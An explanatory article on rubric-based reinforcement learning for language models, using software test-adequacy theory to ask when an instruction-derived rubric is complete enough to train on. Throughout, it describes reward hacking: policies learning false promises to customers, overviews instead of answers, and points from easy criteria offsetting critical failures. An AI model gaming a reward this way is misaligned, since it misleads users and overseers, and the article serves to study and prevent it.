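# How to tell whether a rubric written from an instruction is complete enough to train on

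## How an instruction becomes a rubric and a rubric becomes a reward

A rubric is a list of explicit criteria for judging a piece of work. Teachers use rubrics to mark essays consistently. Developers of large language models adopted them, first to grade their models' answers and then, from about 2025, to train models on the grades. Experts can write these rubrics by hand, but this is expensive. For HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 dialogues, according to *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey of the field by Chen, Han and colleagues (2026). So another language model often writes the rubric, sometimes from nothing but the user's instruction. If that rubric leaves out something the user wanted, training does not encourage it and may well remove it from the model's answers. Software engineers face a similar problem,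 because a program can pass every test and still be broken. They have spent decades developing ways to measure how thorough a set of tests is, and similar measures might show what a rubric is missing before training starts.

### What reinforcement learning does to a language model

A language model writes text one small piece at a time, drawing each piece from a probability distribution. Reinforcement learning shifts those probabilities by trial and error. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook, sets out the usual loop. The model in training, known as the policy, receives a prompt and writes a complete response. It then gets one number, the reward, for the response as a whole. An update makes responses with a high reward more likely and responses with a low reward less likely, and the loop starts again with another prompt. In symbols, training looks for the policy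 π that achieves

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right]-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)$$

where *x* is the prompt, *y* the response and *r* the reward. The second term measures how far the policy has drifted from π_ref, the model as it stood before this training, and β sets how much the drift counts. This penalty stops the policy from throwing away what it learned earlier. It cannot supply a requirement that *r* lacks.

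In mathematics, a program can compute the reward by comparing the final answer with the known one, and in coding it can run tests. No program can do the same for a medical explanation or a letter to a customer. One older solution is to train a separate reward model on people's preferences between pairs of responses, but *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) notes that such models tend to pick up on superficial features like length and formatting. The paper proposes rubrics as a middle way between programmatic checks and preference-based reward models, with a reward made up of parts that a person can read.

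### From verdicts to a reward

Suppose an instruction asks for an email of at most 120 words that declines a refund a customer requested after 45 days, cites the shop's 30-day policy and offers store credit. A model turns this instruction into the following rubric.

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Declines the refund | 3 |
| Cites the 30-day policy | 3 |
| Offers store credit | 2 |
| Is polite | 2 |

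Each line of the rubric is a criterion, one requirement that someone can check, and its weight is how much it counts. The rubric is missing two requirements. One is the length limit, which the instruction states outright. The other is that the email must promise nothing untrue, which nobody wrote down because it is obvious.

A judge, usually another language model, then decides whether a response meets each criterion. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) describes open-source software that asks the judge about each criterion in a separate call and requests a verdict of "met" or "unmet" with a short reason. Separate calls keep the verdict on one criterion from influencing the next. Some criteria do not need a language model. *RubricHub* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a collection of about 110,000 rubrics, uses ordinary programs to check word counts and formats.

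The standard way to turn verdicts into a reward is a normalised weighted sum. Gunjal and colleagues write it as

$$r(x,y)=\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\,c_j(x,y)}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

where *k* is the number of criteria, *w_j* is the weight of criterion *j*, and *c_j* is 1 if the response meets that criterion and 0 if it does not. Dividing by the total weight puts every reward between 0 and 1, so that a rubric with twenty criteria does not outweigh one with four.

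Here is a good email, at 59 words:

> Dear customer, Thank you for writing to us about your order. Our policy allows refunds within 30 days of purchase. Your request came after 45 days, so we are unable to refund it. We can offer you store credit instead. If you would like it, please reply to this email and we will arrange it. Kind regards, Customer Services

It meets all four criteria and earns (3 + 3 + 2 + 2)/10 = 1. Without the offer of store credit it would earn 8/10 = 0.8. Now a bad one, at 146 words:

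> Dear customer, Thank you so much for writing to us. We know how disappointing it is when a purchase does not work out, and we are truly sorry that this one did not. We value every customer, and we read your message with great care. Our policy allows refunds within 30 days of purchase. Your request came after 45 days, so we are unable to refund your order. We hope you will understand that the same rule applies to everyone. What we can offer you is store credit. The credit never expires, it is worth twice what you paid, and it will be in your account within the hour. You can spend it on anything in the shop, including sale items. Thank you again for your patience, your kindness and your loyalty. We look forward very much to seeing you again soon. Kind regards, Customer Services

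The shop offers none of the terms that the email promises in its sentence about the credit. The email is also too long, yet it earns 10/10, a reward of 1. A curt but honest forty-word email that declines, cites the policy and offers the credit would lose the two points for politeness and score only 0.8.

The policy learns from such comparisons. Gunjal and colleagues sample 16 responses to each prompt, score them all, and update the policy with the GRPO algorithm, which makes responses that score above their group's average more likely. If two emails differ only in length or honesty, this rubric gives them the same reward, so the update doesn't favour either. If false promises make an email read as more polite, the update makes such promises more likely.

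Rubrics can also contain criteria for things a response should avoid, with negative weights, and here the formulas differ. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give credit for each fault that the response avoids:

$$r=\frac{\sum_{w_j>0} w_j c_j+\sum_{w_j<0}|w_j|\,(1-c_j)}{\sum_j |w_j|}$$

Rao and Callison-Burch instead subtract a penalty for each fault, divide by the total of the positive weights, and limit the result to between 0 and 1. Suppose the refund rubric gains a fifth criterion, "promises something untrue", with weight −3. The good email scores 1 under both formulas. The bad email scores 10/13, or about 0.77, under the first formula and 0.7 under the second. An empty reply scores 3/13, or about 0.23, under the first formula because it promises nothing untrue, and 0 under the second.

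Instead of adding up verdicts, Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single rating from 1 to 10. The models they trained this way did best overall. However, nobody can trace the rating back to particular criteria, which makes it harder to find out what a given criterion contributes.

### Three ways to write the rubric

The simplest method, used in TICK (Cook and colleagues, 2024), is to ask a language model to split the instruction into yes/no questions. For the refund email, a careful split would produce "Does the email have at most 120 words?" and questions about the refund, the policy and the credit. It probably wouldn't produce a question about false promises, since the instruction doesn't mention them. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) also worry that a direct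 split may do little more than repeat the instruction.

Their own method first collects responses of varying quality from four models with between half a billion and 7 billion parameters. A larger model then reads the instruction with these responses, lists every way a response might fail, and gives each item a weight from 0 to 100. If one of the sampled emails had promised double credit, the list might well have included untrue promises. The approach is presumably limited by its sample, because a policy some way into training may make mistakes that the small models' responses didn't show.

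Viswanathan and colleagues compared the two kinds of checklist by hand for 50 instructions, preferring the one based on sample responses 56% of the time and the direct one 38%. GPT-4o's comparisons for 500 instructions also favored the sample-based lists. Training on these lists worked better too, though the researchers trained on pairs of responses, a better and a worse one by checklist score, rather than using the loop described above. The two evaluations gave opposite results on completeness. Sample-based lists scored 82.0 for comprehensiveness and direct lists 74.0 when checked by hand, but GPT-4o scored them 64.8 and 69.2. The different sets of instructions may explain some of this difference, but it remains unclear which method omits less.

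Gunjal and colleagues give the rubric writer a reference answer, written by an expert or a stronger model, as a substitute for expert guidance. The writer produces 7 to 20 criteria and labels each as essential, important, optional or a pitfall. In their test on 1,000 HealthBench conversations, models trained on rubrics written with reference answers scored 35.9%, compared with 32.0% for rubrics written without them and 34.8% for rubrics written by physicians. The reference answer seems to help, at least in medicine, though HealthBench also grades with rubrics, so models score well on it for doing the sort of thing rubrics contain.

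A rubric written from a reference answer can inherit its mistakes. In one of Gunjal and colleagues' medical examples, which asks how much sodium bicarbonate a patient needs, the reference answer recommends about 150 milliequivalents. The rubric makes that figure an essential criterion, so if the reference were wrong, the reward would be too. A good answer also shows what a response should contain much more clearly than what it should avoid. The good refund email contains no false promise, but nothing in the text draws attention to that. Gunjal and colleagues found that removing the pitfall criteria from their rubrics left the score unchanged at 37.2%, and suggest that models are poor at guessing which pitfalls matter.

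Newer generators combine these ingredients. Li and colleagues warn of "rubric drift", in which criteria written from the query alone become generic or lose touch with the task. They therefore show the rubric writer a response, merge the rubrics of several models, and then compare pairs of very good responses to find finer distinctions to add. Their rubrics for writing and medicine average more than 30 criteria. *Rubricon* (2026) searches directly for omissions: one step generates a response to satisfy the current rubric, a reviewer lists what is still missing, and a further step turns the valid gaps into new criteria. The prompt for that last step rules out gaps that only reflect one particular way of solving the task.

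### From intention to verdict

However the rubric comes about, what the user wants reaches the policy through a chain:

intention → instruction → rubric → verdict

Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, describe a system made up of a policy, a rubric generator, a judge and a rule for combining scores, together with any general principles that apply to every prompt. All the prompt-specific parts work from the instruction, so information is first lost when people write the instruction and leave out what a competent reader would fill in. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 1,147 response pairs with rubrics that people wrote from the instructions, gives two examples. An explanation of blockchain for grandparents should avoid jargon, and a walking tour for the elderly needs rest breaks and accessible routes.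 A good rubric writer can infer requirements like these, and can also infer that a shop should not lie to its customers. But it cannot infer when the shop's credit expires, and without that date a judge may not recognise a lie about it. Chen and colleagues describe QUBRIC, a 2026 method whose developers concluded that open-ended queries inevitably produce rubrics with too few constraints, and that the query has to change along with the rubric.

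General principles can close part of this gap. Adding a criterion against untrue promises to every rubric would at least ask the judge to check for them. It would not cover the 120-word limit, which is specific to this instruction. Gunjal and colleagues also found that training with only a fixed list of generic criteria produced worse models than training with rubrics specific to each prompt.

Even good methods for generating a rubric from an instruction lose many of its requirements. Zhang and colleagues compared criteria from five automatic methods with human rubrics. TICK recovered 26.3% of the human criteria. The best method, CheckEval, recovered 53.8%, probably because it starts from general criteria that people wrote. Between 54% and 76% of the generated criteria matched nothing in the human rubrics. Some of these extra criteria may be harmless detail, since the human rubrics list only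 essential conditions, but others are harmful. For example, one user asked what the savings would be on "120000 for 30 year" and gave no interest rate. The human rubric required the response to ask for the rate. The generated rubric left this out and checked the arithmetic, so it favoured a response that made up a rate of 3% over one that asked.

In the last step, the judge can misread a response, for instance by crediting a criterion that the response only half meets, and that kind of error needs its own tests. The weighted sum then combines the verdicts into one number, which can hide a serious failure even when every verdict is correct. For example, an email that grants the refund defeats the purpose of the instruction, but it still earns 7/10 if it cites the policy, also offers credit and stays polite.

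### Reward hacking

*RubricArmor* (2026), which proposes a way to repair rubrics before training, uses the definition of reward hacking from Skalse and colleagues (2022): the policy improves on an imperfect proxy for the true objective while getting worse on the objective itself. A rubric reward is always such a proxy. Reward hacking requires no intent, because training updates favour whatever scores well, including responses that score well for the wrong reasons. Viswanathan and colleagues saw this early on, when some of their models began to write a high-level overview of a response instead of the response itself. They added a criterion to every checklist, at the maximum weight, requiring the response to address the request directly and without off-topic material. Mahmoud and colleagues separate two sources of the problem. The first is the judge, which may mark criteria as met when a better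 judge would not. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, plant known biases in a judge to study how policies exploit them. The second is the rubric, which may be at fault even when the judge applies it correctly. Mahmoud and colleagues found that a stronger judge did not prevent the harm in this case. The 146-word refund email is an example of the second source, because the reward is wrong even though all four verdicts are right.

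## What it means for a rubric to be adequate

The 146-word refund email earned full marks because its rubric was incomplete. But no rubric lists everything, so we need to know how much one can leave out before training on it does harm. Software engineers call a set of tests adequate if it is thorough enough for its purpose, and they call a rule or score for deciding this an adequacy criterion.

### A perfect test, and why nobody can use it

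A tester can usually run a program on only a few of its possible inputs, so the choice of inputs matters. In *Toward a Theory of Test Data Selection*, Goodenough and Gerhart (1975) asked when success on the chosen inputs proves that the program is correct on every possible input. Their answer concerns the tester's rule for choosing inputs, such as "pick inputs that together run every statement in the program". They call this rule a test criterion, but "selection rule" avoids confusion with the criteria in a rubric.

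The rule needs two properties, which Bougé (1985), in *A Contribution to the Theory of Program Testing*, writes as formulas. Let OK(*d*) mean that the program gives the right output for input *d*, let *C*(*T*) mean that the set of inputs *T* satisfies the rule, and let *S*(*T*) mean that the program succeeds on every input in *T*. The rule is reliable if all the sets that satisfy it give the same result:

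$$C(T_1)\wedge C(T_2)\;\Rightarrow\;\bigl(S(T_1)\Leftrightarrow S(T_2)\bigr)$$

The rule is valid if, whenever the program is wrong on some input, at least one set that satisfies the rule makes it fail:

$$\neg \mathrm{OK}(d)\;\Rightarrow\;\exists\, T:\; C(T)\wedge\neg S(T)$$

Goodenough and Gerhart proved that if a rule is both valid and reliable, a program that succeeds on a single test set satisfying the rule is correct. Suppose the program succeeds on one such set but is wrong on some input. Because the rule is valid, the program fails on some other set that satisfies the rule. Because the rule is reliable, the program must then fail on the first set too, which contradicts the assumption.

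Such a rule is hard to find. Suppose a program should double a whole number but squares it instead, so it is right only for 0 and 2. The rule "use only 0 and 2" is reliable, since the program always passes, but not valid. "Use any one number" is valid but not reliable, because the result depends on the number. "Include 3" is both, but a tester has no reason to insist on 3 without already knowing something about the fault.

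Under these definitions, every rule is reliable, valid or both, as *Error Propagation and Elimination in Computer Programs* (Morell and Hamlet, 1981) explains. If a rule isn't valid, no test set that satisfies it ever fails, so the results all agree and the rule is reliable. For a program with no faults, every rule has both properties, even one that asks for no tests at all. Whether a rule has both therefore depends on the program's faults, which the tester is still trying to find. Howden showed in 1976 that no computable rule can guarantee both properties for every program, according to *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy* (Zhu, Hall and May, 1997).

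Ordinary rules fall well short of this. In one of Morell and Hamlet's examples, a program is supposed to return the larger of *a* and *b*, but it returns −*a* whenever *a* is not the larger. The inputs (1, −1) and (−1, 1) together cover every statement and every path, and both give the right answer. The input (1, 2) gives −1 instead of 2.

Proving that a rubric is complete would require a list of every way a response can go wrong. With such a list, it would be easier to write the missing criteria than to prove the rubric complete.

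### What testers use instead

After these results, researchers settled for approximations. Zhu and colleagues define an adequacy criterion as a function of a program, its specification and a set of tests. In one form, the function returns yes or no, meaning that the tester can stop or must continue. In the other, it returns a number from 0 to 1, and the tester can stop once the number reaches a chosen threshold. Coverage and mutation score, which later sections apply to rubrics, are both numbers of this kind.

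A manager can use such a number to set a target before testing begins, and a tester can use it to see which parts of the program still need tests and when to stop. It also adds to the confidence people can place in an estimate of how dependable the program is. Rubric developers could similarly use one to set a minimum before training, find the next criterion to write and leave out criteria that add nothing. But Zhu and colleagues caution that the exact relationship between any adequacy criterion and the correctness of the software remains unclear, so a high number may be weak evidence of correctness.

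In 1986 Weyuker proposed eleven axioms that any sensible adequacy criterion for programs should satisfy. Zhu and colleagues list them, and four of the simplest are a useful first check on the idea of an adequate rubric.

| Axiom | What it requires of tests | Does it hold for rubrics? |
|---|---|---|
| Applicability | Every program has an adequate set of tests | Not always: the instruction may lack a fact that the rubric needs |
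| Non-exhaustive applicability | For some program, an adequate set leaves out some possible inputs | Yes: a few criteria can be enough for a simple request |
| Monotonicity | An adequate set stays adequate when it gains more tests | No, if the reward is a normalised weighted sum |
| Inadequate empty set | No program is adequately tested with no tests | Yes: without criteria, every response gets the same reward |

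Critics pointed out in 1989 that the axioms don't distinguish between most of the adequacy criteria in use, so satisfying them proves little. Violating an axiom is more informative, and the monotonicity axiom matters a great deal for rubrics.

### From programs to responses

These ideas carry over to rubrics if the response is treated as the program, each criterion as a test, the rubric as the test suite and the intended behaviour as the specification. *Programs, Tests, and Oracles* (Staats, Whalen and Heimdahl, 2011) uses "specification" to mean what the software should really do, rather than a requirements document that may itself be wrong. The instruction is more like that document.

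Rubric criteria differ from software tests in four ways. First, a software test has an input and a way to decide whether the output is right, which testers call an oracle. A finished email has no inputs to vary, so a criterion for it is closer to an oracle than to a whole test. It describes what to look for in an output that already exists.

Test results and verdicts also combine differently. A program fails if it fails any test, whereas a response that fails one criterion loses some points and can still score well.

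A third difference is that testers can usually examine the program they are testing. Zhu and colleagues' function takes the program as an argument, so the same set of tests can be adequate for one program but not for another. A rubric has to work for every response the policy might write to the instruction, and most of those responses don't exist when the rubric is written.

The most important difference is that training optimises against the rubric. In ordinary testing, nobody searches through thousands of programs for the ones that do best on the test suite. Some testing methods even assume that the code is already close to correct, which Morell and Hamlet call the "competent programmer hypothesis". A policy in training moves toward whatever earns reward. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a paper on rubric rewards in medicine and other fields, describes training runs of 300 updates,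 each with 64 prompts and 8 responses per prompt, for a total of 153,600 responses per run.

### Four senses of adequacy

A rubric can be adequate in several senses. Let τ be a pass mark, such as 0.8, and suppose someone who knows the intended behaviour can tell which responses are good and which of two responses is better.

| Sense | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Acceptance | Every good response scores at least τ |
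| Rejection | Every bad response scores below τ |
| Ranking | If one response is better than another, it scores higher |
| Exploit resistance | No bad response within the policy's reach scores at least τ |

At a pass mark of 0.8, the refund rubric accepts the good email, which scores 1, and the curt but honest one, which scores 0.8. It rejects an email that grants the refund, which scores 0.7. But it also accepts the email with false promises, which scores 1, and ranks it above the curt one. Whether the rubric resists exploits depends on the model being trained. The missing criterion does no harm if the model never invents terms for store credit, but if it sometimes does, training may make the habit more common.

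Acceptance and rejection have exact counterparts in software testing. Staats and colleagues call an oracle complete if it passes every correct result, and sound if every result it passes is correct. The terms are easy to confuse here because a rubric that leaves something out is incomplete in the everyday sense, but in their terms it is usually unsound, since it passes responses it should reject.

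Ranking doesn't depend on a pass mark. A rubric could put every response in the right order while giving the best one only 0.3. It would fail acceptance with a pass mark of 0.8, but it could still train a model well, because GRPO compares responses to the same prompt with one another. A rubric that gives 1 to every good response and 0 to every bad one passes both acceptance and rejection. But if all 16 responses to a prompt are bad, they all score 0, and the policy can't learn that some are nearly right.

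Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, work with ranking. They want criteria to be informative, comprehensive and non-redundant, and they derive a limit on how often a weighted sum puts two responses in the wrong order. In simplified form, it is

$$P(\text{wrong order})\;\le\;\exp\left(-\frac{(w^{\top}\mu)^2}{2\,w^{\top}\Sigma w}\right)$$

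where *w* holds the weights, μ measures how strongly each criterion favours the better response on average, and Σ describes how large the criteria's errors are and how far they go together. Suppose a hundred equally weighted criteria each pick the better response 60% of the time. If their errors are independent, the limit is about 0.14. If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, the limit rises to about 0.96, which guarantees almost nothing. A long rubric that repeats itself can therefore be much weaker than it looks.

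Shen and colleagues also found that a poor rubric can be worse than none. On 350 pairs of responses from JudgeBench, a set of difficult comparisons, GPT-4o chose the better response 55.6% of the time without a rubric. Its accuracy fell to 42.9% with rubrics written from the prompt alone, and rose to 66.8% when the rubric writer also saw sample responses.

A rubric can do well on average on such pairs and still be exploitable. The limit above assumes that each criterion favours the better response on average over a fixed collection of pairs, but training changes that collection. If one response in 10,000 exploits a gap in its rubric, a check of 100 responses has about a 1% chance of including one. A training run of 153,600 responses would include about 15 even if the rate never rose, and the rate is likely to rise once those responses earn high rewards.

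### Why complete protection is too much to ask

The strictest version of exploit resistance would drop the words "within the policy's reach". It would require that no change of policy whatever could raise the rubric score while making the responses worse. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give this idea a formal definition. Write *J*₁(π) for the average true reward of policy π, and *J*₂(π) for its average proxy reward, which here is the rubric score. The two rewards are hackable if there are policies π and π′ with

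$$J_1(\pi)<J_1(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi)>J_2(\pi')$$

π scores higher on the proxy, but π′ is better. If no such pair exists, the rewards are unhackable. Ties are allowed, so an unhackable proxy may give equal scores to policies that differ in quality, as long as it never scores the worse one higher.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because it never scores a worse result above a better one. If the proxy counts only the attic, it is hackable, because cleaning just the attic scores 1 and cleaning just the other two rooms scores 0, although the owner would prefer the two clean rooms. Roughly, omissions are safe when the things left out together matter less than any single thing that remains.

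The refund rubric, with its weights of 3, 3, 2 and 2, leaves even less room for omissions, because two emails with different scores can be just 1 point apart. One might only decline the refund, for 3 points, and the other only offer store credit, for 2. If the first makes false promises, the second is honest, and honesty should count for more than 1 point, the rubric ranks them in the wrong order. Omissions are safe only if together they are worth no more than 1 point on the rubric's scale.

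That allowance disappears once policies can be random, as language models are. Suppose one policy's emails are always honest and meet all four criteria, except that one in a hundred is impolite. Its average score is 9.98 out of 10. Another policy always meets all four criteria but always makes false promises, so it scores 10. The dishonest policy ranks higher, which is wrong if honesty is worth more than the 0.02-point difference. If the honest policy is impolite only once in a million emails, that threshold falls to 0.000002 points. Anyone can construct such a pair for any omission that matters, however little, by making the lapse rare enough.

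Skalse and colleagues prove that, over all random policies, a proxy that isn't constant can be unhackable only if it orders every policy exactly as the true reward does. Considering only policies that already score well on the proxy doesn't remove this limit. For a finite set of policies, useful unhackable proxies always exist, but a particular rubric may not be one of them. Skalse and colleagues also cite a result by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) that is close to the case of an incomplete rubric. It shows that, under certain economic assumptions, optimising a proxy that leaves out some of what matters can drive the true reward arbitrarily low.

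Unhackability is too strict a test for rubrics. Practically every rubric fails it, so it can't distinguish a slightly incomplete rubric from a dangerous one. It also depends only on whether a harmful change exists, not on whether training would ever make that change. Skalse and colleagues call their definitions conservative and suggest studying what happens under limited optimisation.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, give a weaker definition that depends on a starting point, the base policy. The proxy must correlate with the true reward on the base policy's behaviour, and it is hackable if the policy that maximises it has a lower true reward than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses this definition in its proofs. For a rubric, the natural base policy is the model before training, so the test is whether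 training on the rubric would leave the model worse than it started.

Laidlaw and colleagues' definition is closer to what a developer wants to know, but it can be too lenient. Suppose the untrained model writes rude emails that often grant refunds by mistake. A trained model that fixes both problems but starts making false promises might still be better overall, in which case the definition would not count this as hacking, even though training on the rubric would have taught the model to lie to customers.

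Their work also helps define what "within the policy's reach" means. They prove that a suitable penalty for moving away from the base policy guarantees a minimum improvement in true reward, and that the penalty can be smaller when the correlation is stronger. The penalty β in the training objective plays a similar role, although their theory supports a different measure of distance. A rubric that is adequate for a short run with a strong penalty might therefore be inadequate for a long run with none. Anyone who claims that a rubric resists exploits should state the model, the amount of training and the penalty they assume.

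### Three difficult rubrics

A rubric with no criteria is useless because it cannot rank responses, so a test of adequacy should reject it, but some tests do not. Its weighted sum would divide by zero, so suppose the trainer gives every response the same reward. If that reward is 1, the rubric accepts every good response, and if it is 0, the rubric rejects every bad response and has no exploits. In both cases the rubric is unhackable under Skalse and colleagues' definition, since a constant score never ranks the worse of two policies higher. Staats and colleagues raise a similar problem with an earlier theory of testing, which allowed an oracle that passes every program.

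At the other extreme, a rubric might require the refund email to match a reference answer word for word. It rejects every bad email and leaves nothing to exploit, but it also rejects every good email in different words. Staats and colleagues describe an oracle that expects 1⅓ and fails a program for printing 1.3334, even though the difference doesn't matter to the user. In training, the policy would probably never produce the exact wording, so every response would score 0 and the policy wouldn't change. A less strict rubric that required one particular phrase would teach the policy to use that phrase. The word-for-word rubric would get a perfect score on a test that only counts the bad responses it catches, so tests also need good responses in more than one style.

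The third kind of rubric contains all the right criteria but still rewards the wrong response. Suppose a parent asks about a baby with worrying symptoms. The rubric gives 5 points for saying clearly that the baby needs emergency care and 1 point for each of ten minor pieces of advice. An answer that clearly recommends emergency care and gives four of the minor pieces of advice scores 9/15, or 0.60. An answer that gives all ten but never mentions emergency care scores 10/15, or 0.67. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* calls it compensation when points for easy criteria make up for failing a critical one.

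An optimiser has every reason to exploit it. If *p_i* is the probability that the policy meets criterion *i*, the expected reward, for a rubric with only positive weights, is

$$\mathbb{E}[r]=\sum_i \frac{w_i}{\sum_j w_j}\,p_i$$

Raising *p_i* by a given amount adds the same reward however hard or important the criterion is. A language model can easily add a reminder to drink water, but deciding correctly how urgent a case is takes medical reasoning it may lack. Training will therefore tend to raise scores on the easy criteria first. In tests before training, removing the key recommendation from medical answers changed this kind of reward about as little as harmlessly paraphrasing them did.

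*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* proposes sorting criteria into a few groups and giving credit for a group only if the response meets all of its criteria. If one group contains the emergency recommendation and the four pieces of advice from the first answer, and another contains the other six pieces, the first answer now scores 9/15, or 0.60, and the second 6/15, or 0.40. Each group also has a "failure clause", a condition, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels its credit. But a response can still make up for failing one group by meeting another, and large groups make the grading too strict again. If a policy meets each of five criteria 80% of the time, independently, it meets all five only 33% of the time.

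### When more criteria make a rubric worse

Weyuker's monotonicity axiom, that adding tests should never make a set of tests less adequate, seems hard to dispute. It holds in software because a program must pass every test, so an extra test can only add to the faults caught.

Under a normalised weighted sum, adding criteria can let a bad response pass. In the refund rubric, "declines the refund" has a weight of 3 out of 10, so failing it lowers the score by 0.30. The email that grants the refund defeats the purpose of the instruction, and it scores 7/10, which fails at a pass mark of 0.8. Adding ten trivial criteria with a weight of 1 each, such as "is in English" and "begins with a greeting", raises the total weight to 20, so the same failure lowers the score by only 0.15. If the email meets all the trivial criteria, it now scores 17/20, or 0.85, and passes.

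This effect is dilution. Failing a criterion of weight *w* in a rubric of total weight *W* lowers the score by *w*/*W*. After someone adds criteria of total weight *A*, the same failure lowers it by *w*/(*W* + *A*). Large rubrics are especially prone to dilution. With 30 criteria of equal weight, roughly the size of RubricHub's rubrics for writing and medicine, each failure lowers the score by only about 0.03.

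Dilution alone may do less damage in training than these figures suggest. If every response meets the trivial criteria, all the scores move closer together but their order stays the same. Many versions of GRPO divide by the spread of scores within each group, which cancels this narrowing. The judge's errors on the trivial criteria remain, and they matter more now that the real differences in score are smaller.

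The new criteria do real damage when some responses meet them and others don't, because meeting them can then offset a failure on an original criterion, not just dilute it. An email that meets all four original criteria but only five of the ten trivial ones scores 15/20, or 0.75. The email that wrongly grants the refund but meets all ten trivial criteria scores 0.85. Before the additions, the scores were 1 and 0.7.

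Weyuker found a failure of monotonicity in software testing too. The original mutation criterion broke the axiom because it also required the program to pass its tests, and she suggested dropping that requirement. Rubrics have no such easy fix, because the problem comes from how the reward adds up points. One option is to raise the weights of the critical criteria whenever the rubric grows. To keep the penalty for granting the refund at 0.30 after the ten additions, its weight would have to go from 3 to about 7.3, which would reduce every other criterion's share of the score. Another option is to cap the whole score when a response fails a critical criterion. With either approach, a developer who adds criteria needs to score the old bad responses again, because the longer rubric may no longer reject them.

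## Coverage: whether the rubric addresses every requirement

The simplest way to measure a set of software tests is to see how much of the program they run. Here is a program that adds shipping to an order:

```
shipping = 5
if total > 50:
    shipping = 0
return total + shipping
```

Statement coverage is the share of a program's statements that at least one test runs. One test with a total of 60 runs every statement here, so statement coverage is 100%. Branch coverage is the share of possible decision outcomes that the tests reach. This test makes the condition true, and no test makes it false, so branch coverage is 50%. A second test with a total of 20 would raise it to 100%.

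A tool can measure statement and branch coverage automatically, but neither measure detects code that the programmer forgot to write. If the shop also wanted free shipping for members, the two tests would still reach 100%, because the program has no line for that rule. Coverage is also only loosely related to how many bugs the tests find.

Nobody can find a missing criterion by counting the criteria a rubric already has, so measuring its coverage requires a list of requirements from outside the rubric.

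### Three lists of requirements

Call the rubric *R* and the list *Q*. Coverage is the share of the list that at least one criterion addresses:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(R;Q)=\frac{|\{q\in Q:\ \text{some criterion in } R \text{ addresses } q\}|}{|Q|}$$

Researchers use three versions of this formula, which differ only in the list. Cov(*R*; *E*) uses *E*, the requirements that the instruction states explicitly. Cov(*R*; *H*) uses *H*, the criteria in a rubric that a person wrote for the same instruction. Cov(*R*; *D*) uses *D*, a list of broad dimensions of quality, such as accuracy and tone. The four criteria of the refund rubric (declines the refund, cites the policy, offers credit, is polite) give a different result for each:

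| List | Items on the list | Not covered | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| *E*, explicit requirements | Length limit, refusal, policy, store credit | Length limit | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| *H*, a careful person's rubric | The same four, politeness, truthfulness | Length limit, truthfulness | 4/6 = 0.67 |
| *D*, dimensions of quality | Content, tone | Nothing | 2/2 = 1 |

The rubric is the same in every row. Small changes to a list also change the coverage figure. Splitting the policy requirement into "mentions the policy" and "gives the limit as 30 days" raises explicit coverage to 4/5. Adding accuracy to the list of dimensions lowers coverage of that list to 2/3. A coverage figure therefore means little without its list, and the uncovered items are usually more useful than the figure. Here, the uncovered items are the two faults of the 146-word email. The formula also ignores importance, so leaving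 out truthfulness lowers coverage no more than leaving out the length limit.

Some papers use "coverage" for a different quantity, the weighted share of criteria that a response meets. By that definition, the email with the false promises has a coverage of 1. Rao and Callison-Burch report this kind of coverage for ResearcherBench, a set of 65 research questions with 931 criteria, where Google's Gemini DeepResearch scores 0.69 with one judge and 0.81 with another. Those scores measure the system's answers, not whether the criteria are complete. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) likewise gives the heading "Rubric Coverage Evaluation" to a prompt for judging whether a response covers one criterion.

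### Explicit requirements

*Rubricon*, the rubric generator that searches for omissions, checks whether the rubric covers the prompt's explicit requirements. A model splits the prompt into requirements, marks each as covered, partially covered or uncovered by the current rubric, and then writes new criteria for any that are not fully covered. For the refund email, this step should find the length limit but not truthfulness, which the prompt doesn't explicitly require.

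The step changed very little. Across four benchmarks with expert rubrics, it raised the average number of criteria per rubric from 23.9 to 24.6. On HealthBench, it added about one criterion for every ten rubrics. To check whether the rubrics had improved, the developers ranked eight responses to each task by the generated rubric and by the expert one. The correlation between the two rankings averaged 0.362 both before and after the step.

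The likely reason is that a draft of more than 20 criteria already covers nearly everything the prompt states outright. Later steps that looked for flaws in sample responses raised the correlation to 0.395, so the drafts were missing something other than explicit requirements. Explicit coverage is still worth checking, especially for short rubrics like the one for the refund email, because the check takes little work and a low score is a clear warning. But a high score is weak evidence that the rubric is complete.

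### A human rubric as the reference

RubricBench, a benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, provides a detailed comparison with human rubrics. It also supplied the earlier figures for how many human criteria TICK and CheckEval recover. Two annotators independently wrote a rubric for each instruction without seeing any responses, so they could not tailor the criteria to a particular response. A senior reviewer then merged the two versions and kept only the consensus criteria. Most of the final rubrics have four to six yes/no questions.

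To calculate coverage, a language model compares each generated criterion with the human ones. Two criteria match only if they would accept and reject essentially the same responses, so a general question about quality does not match a question about Markdown structure. Under this rule, longer rubrics did not raise coverage much. RocketEval generated 4.4 criteria per instruction and recovered 35.4% of the human criteria, while Auto-Rubric generated three times as many and recovered 40.4%.

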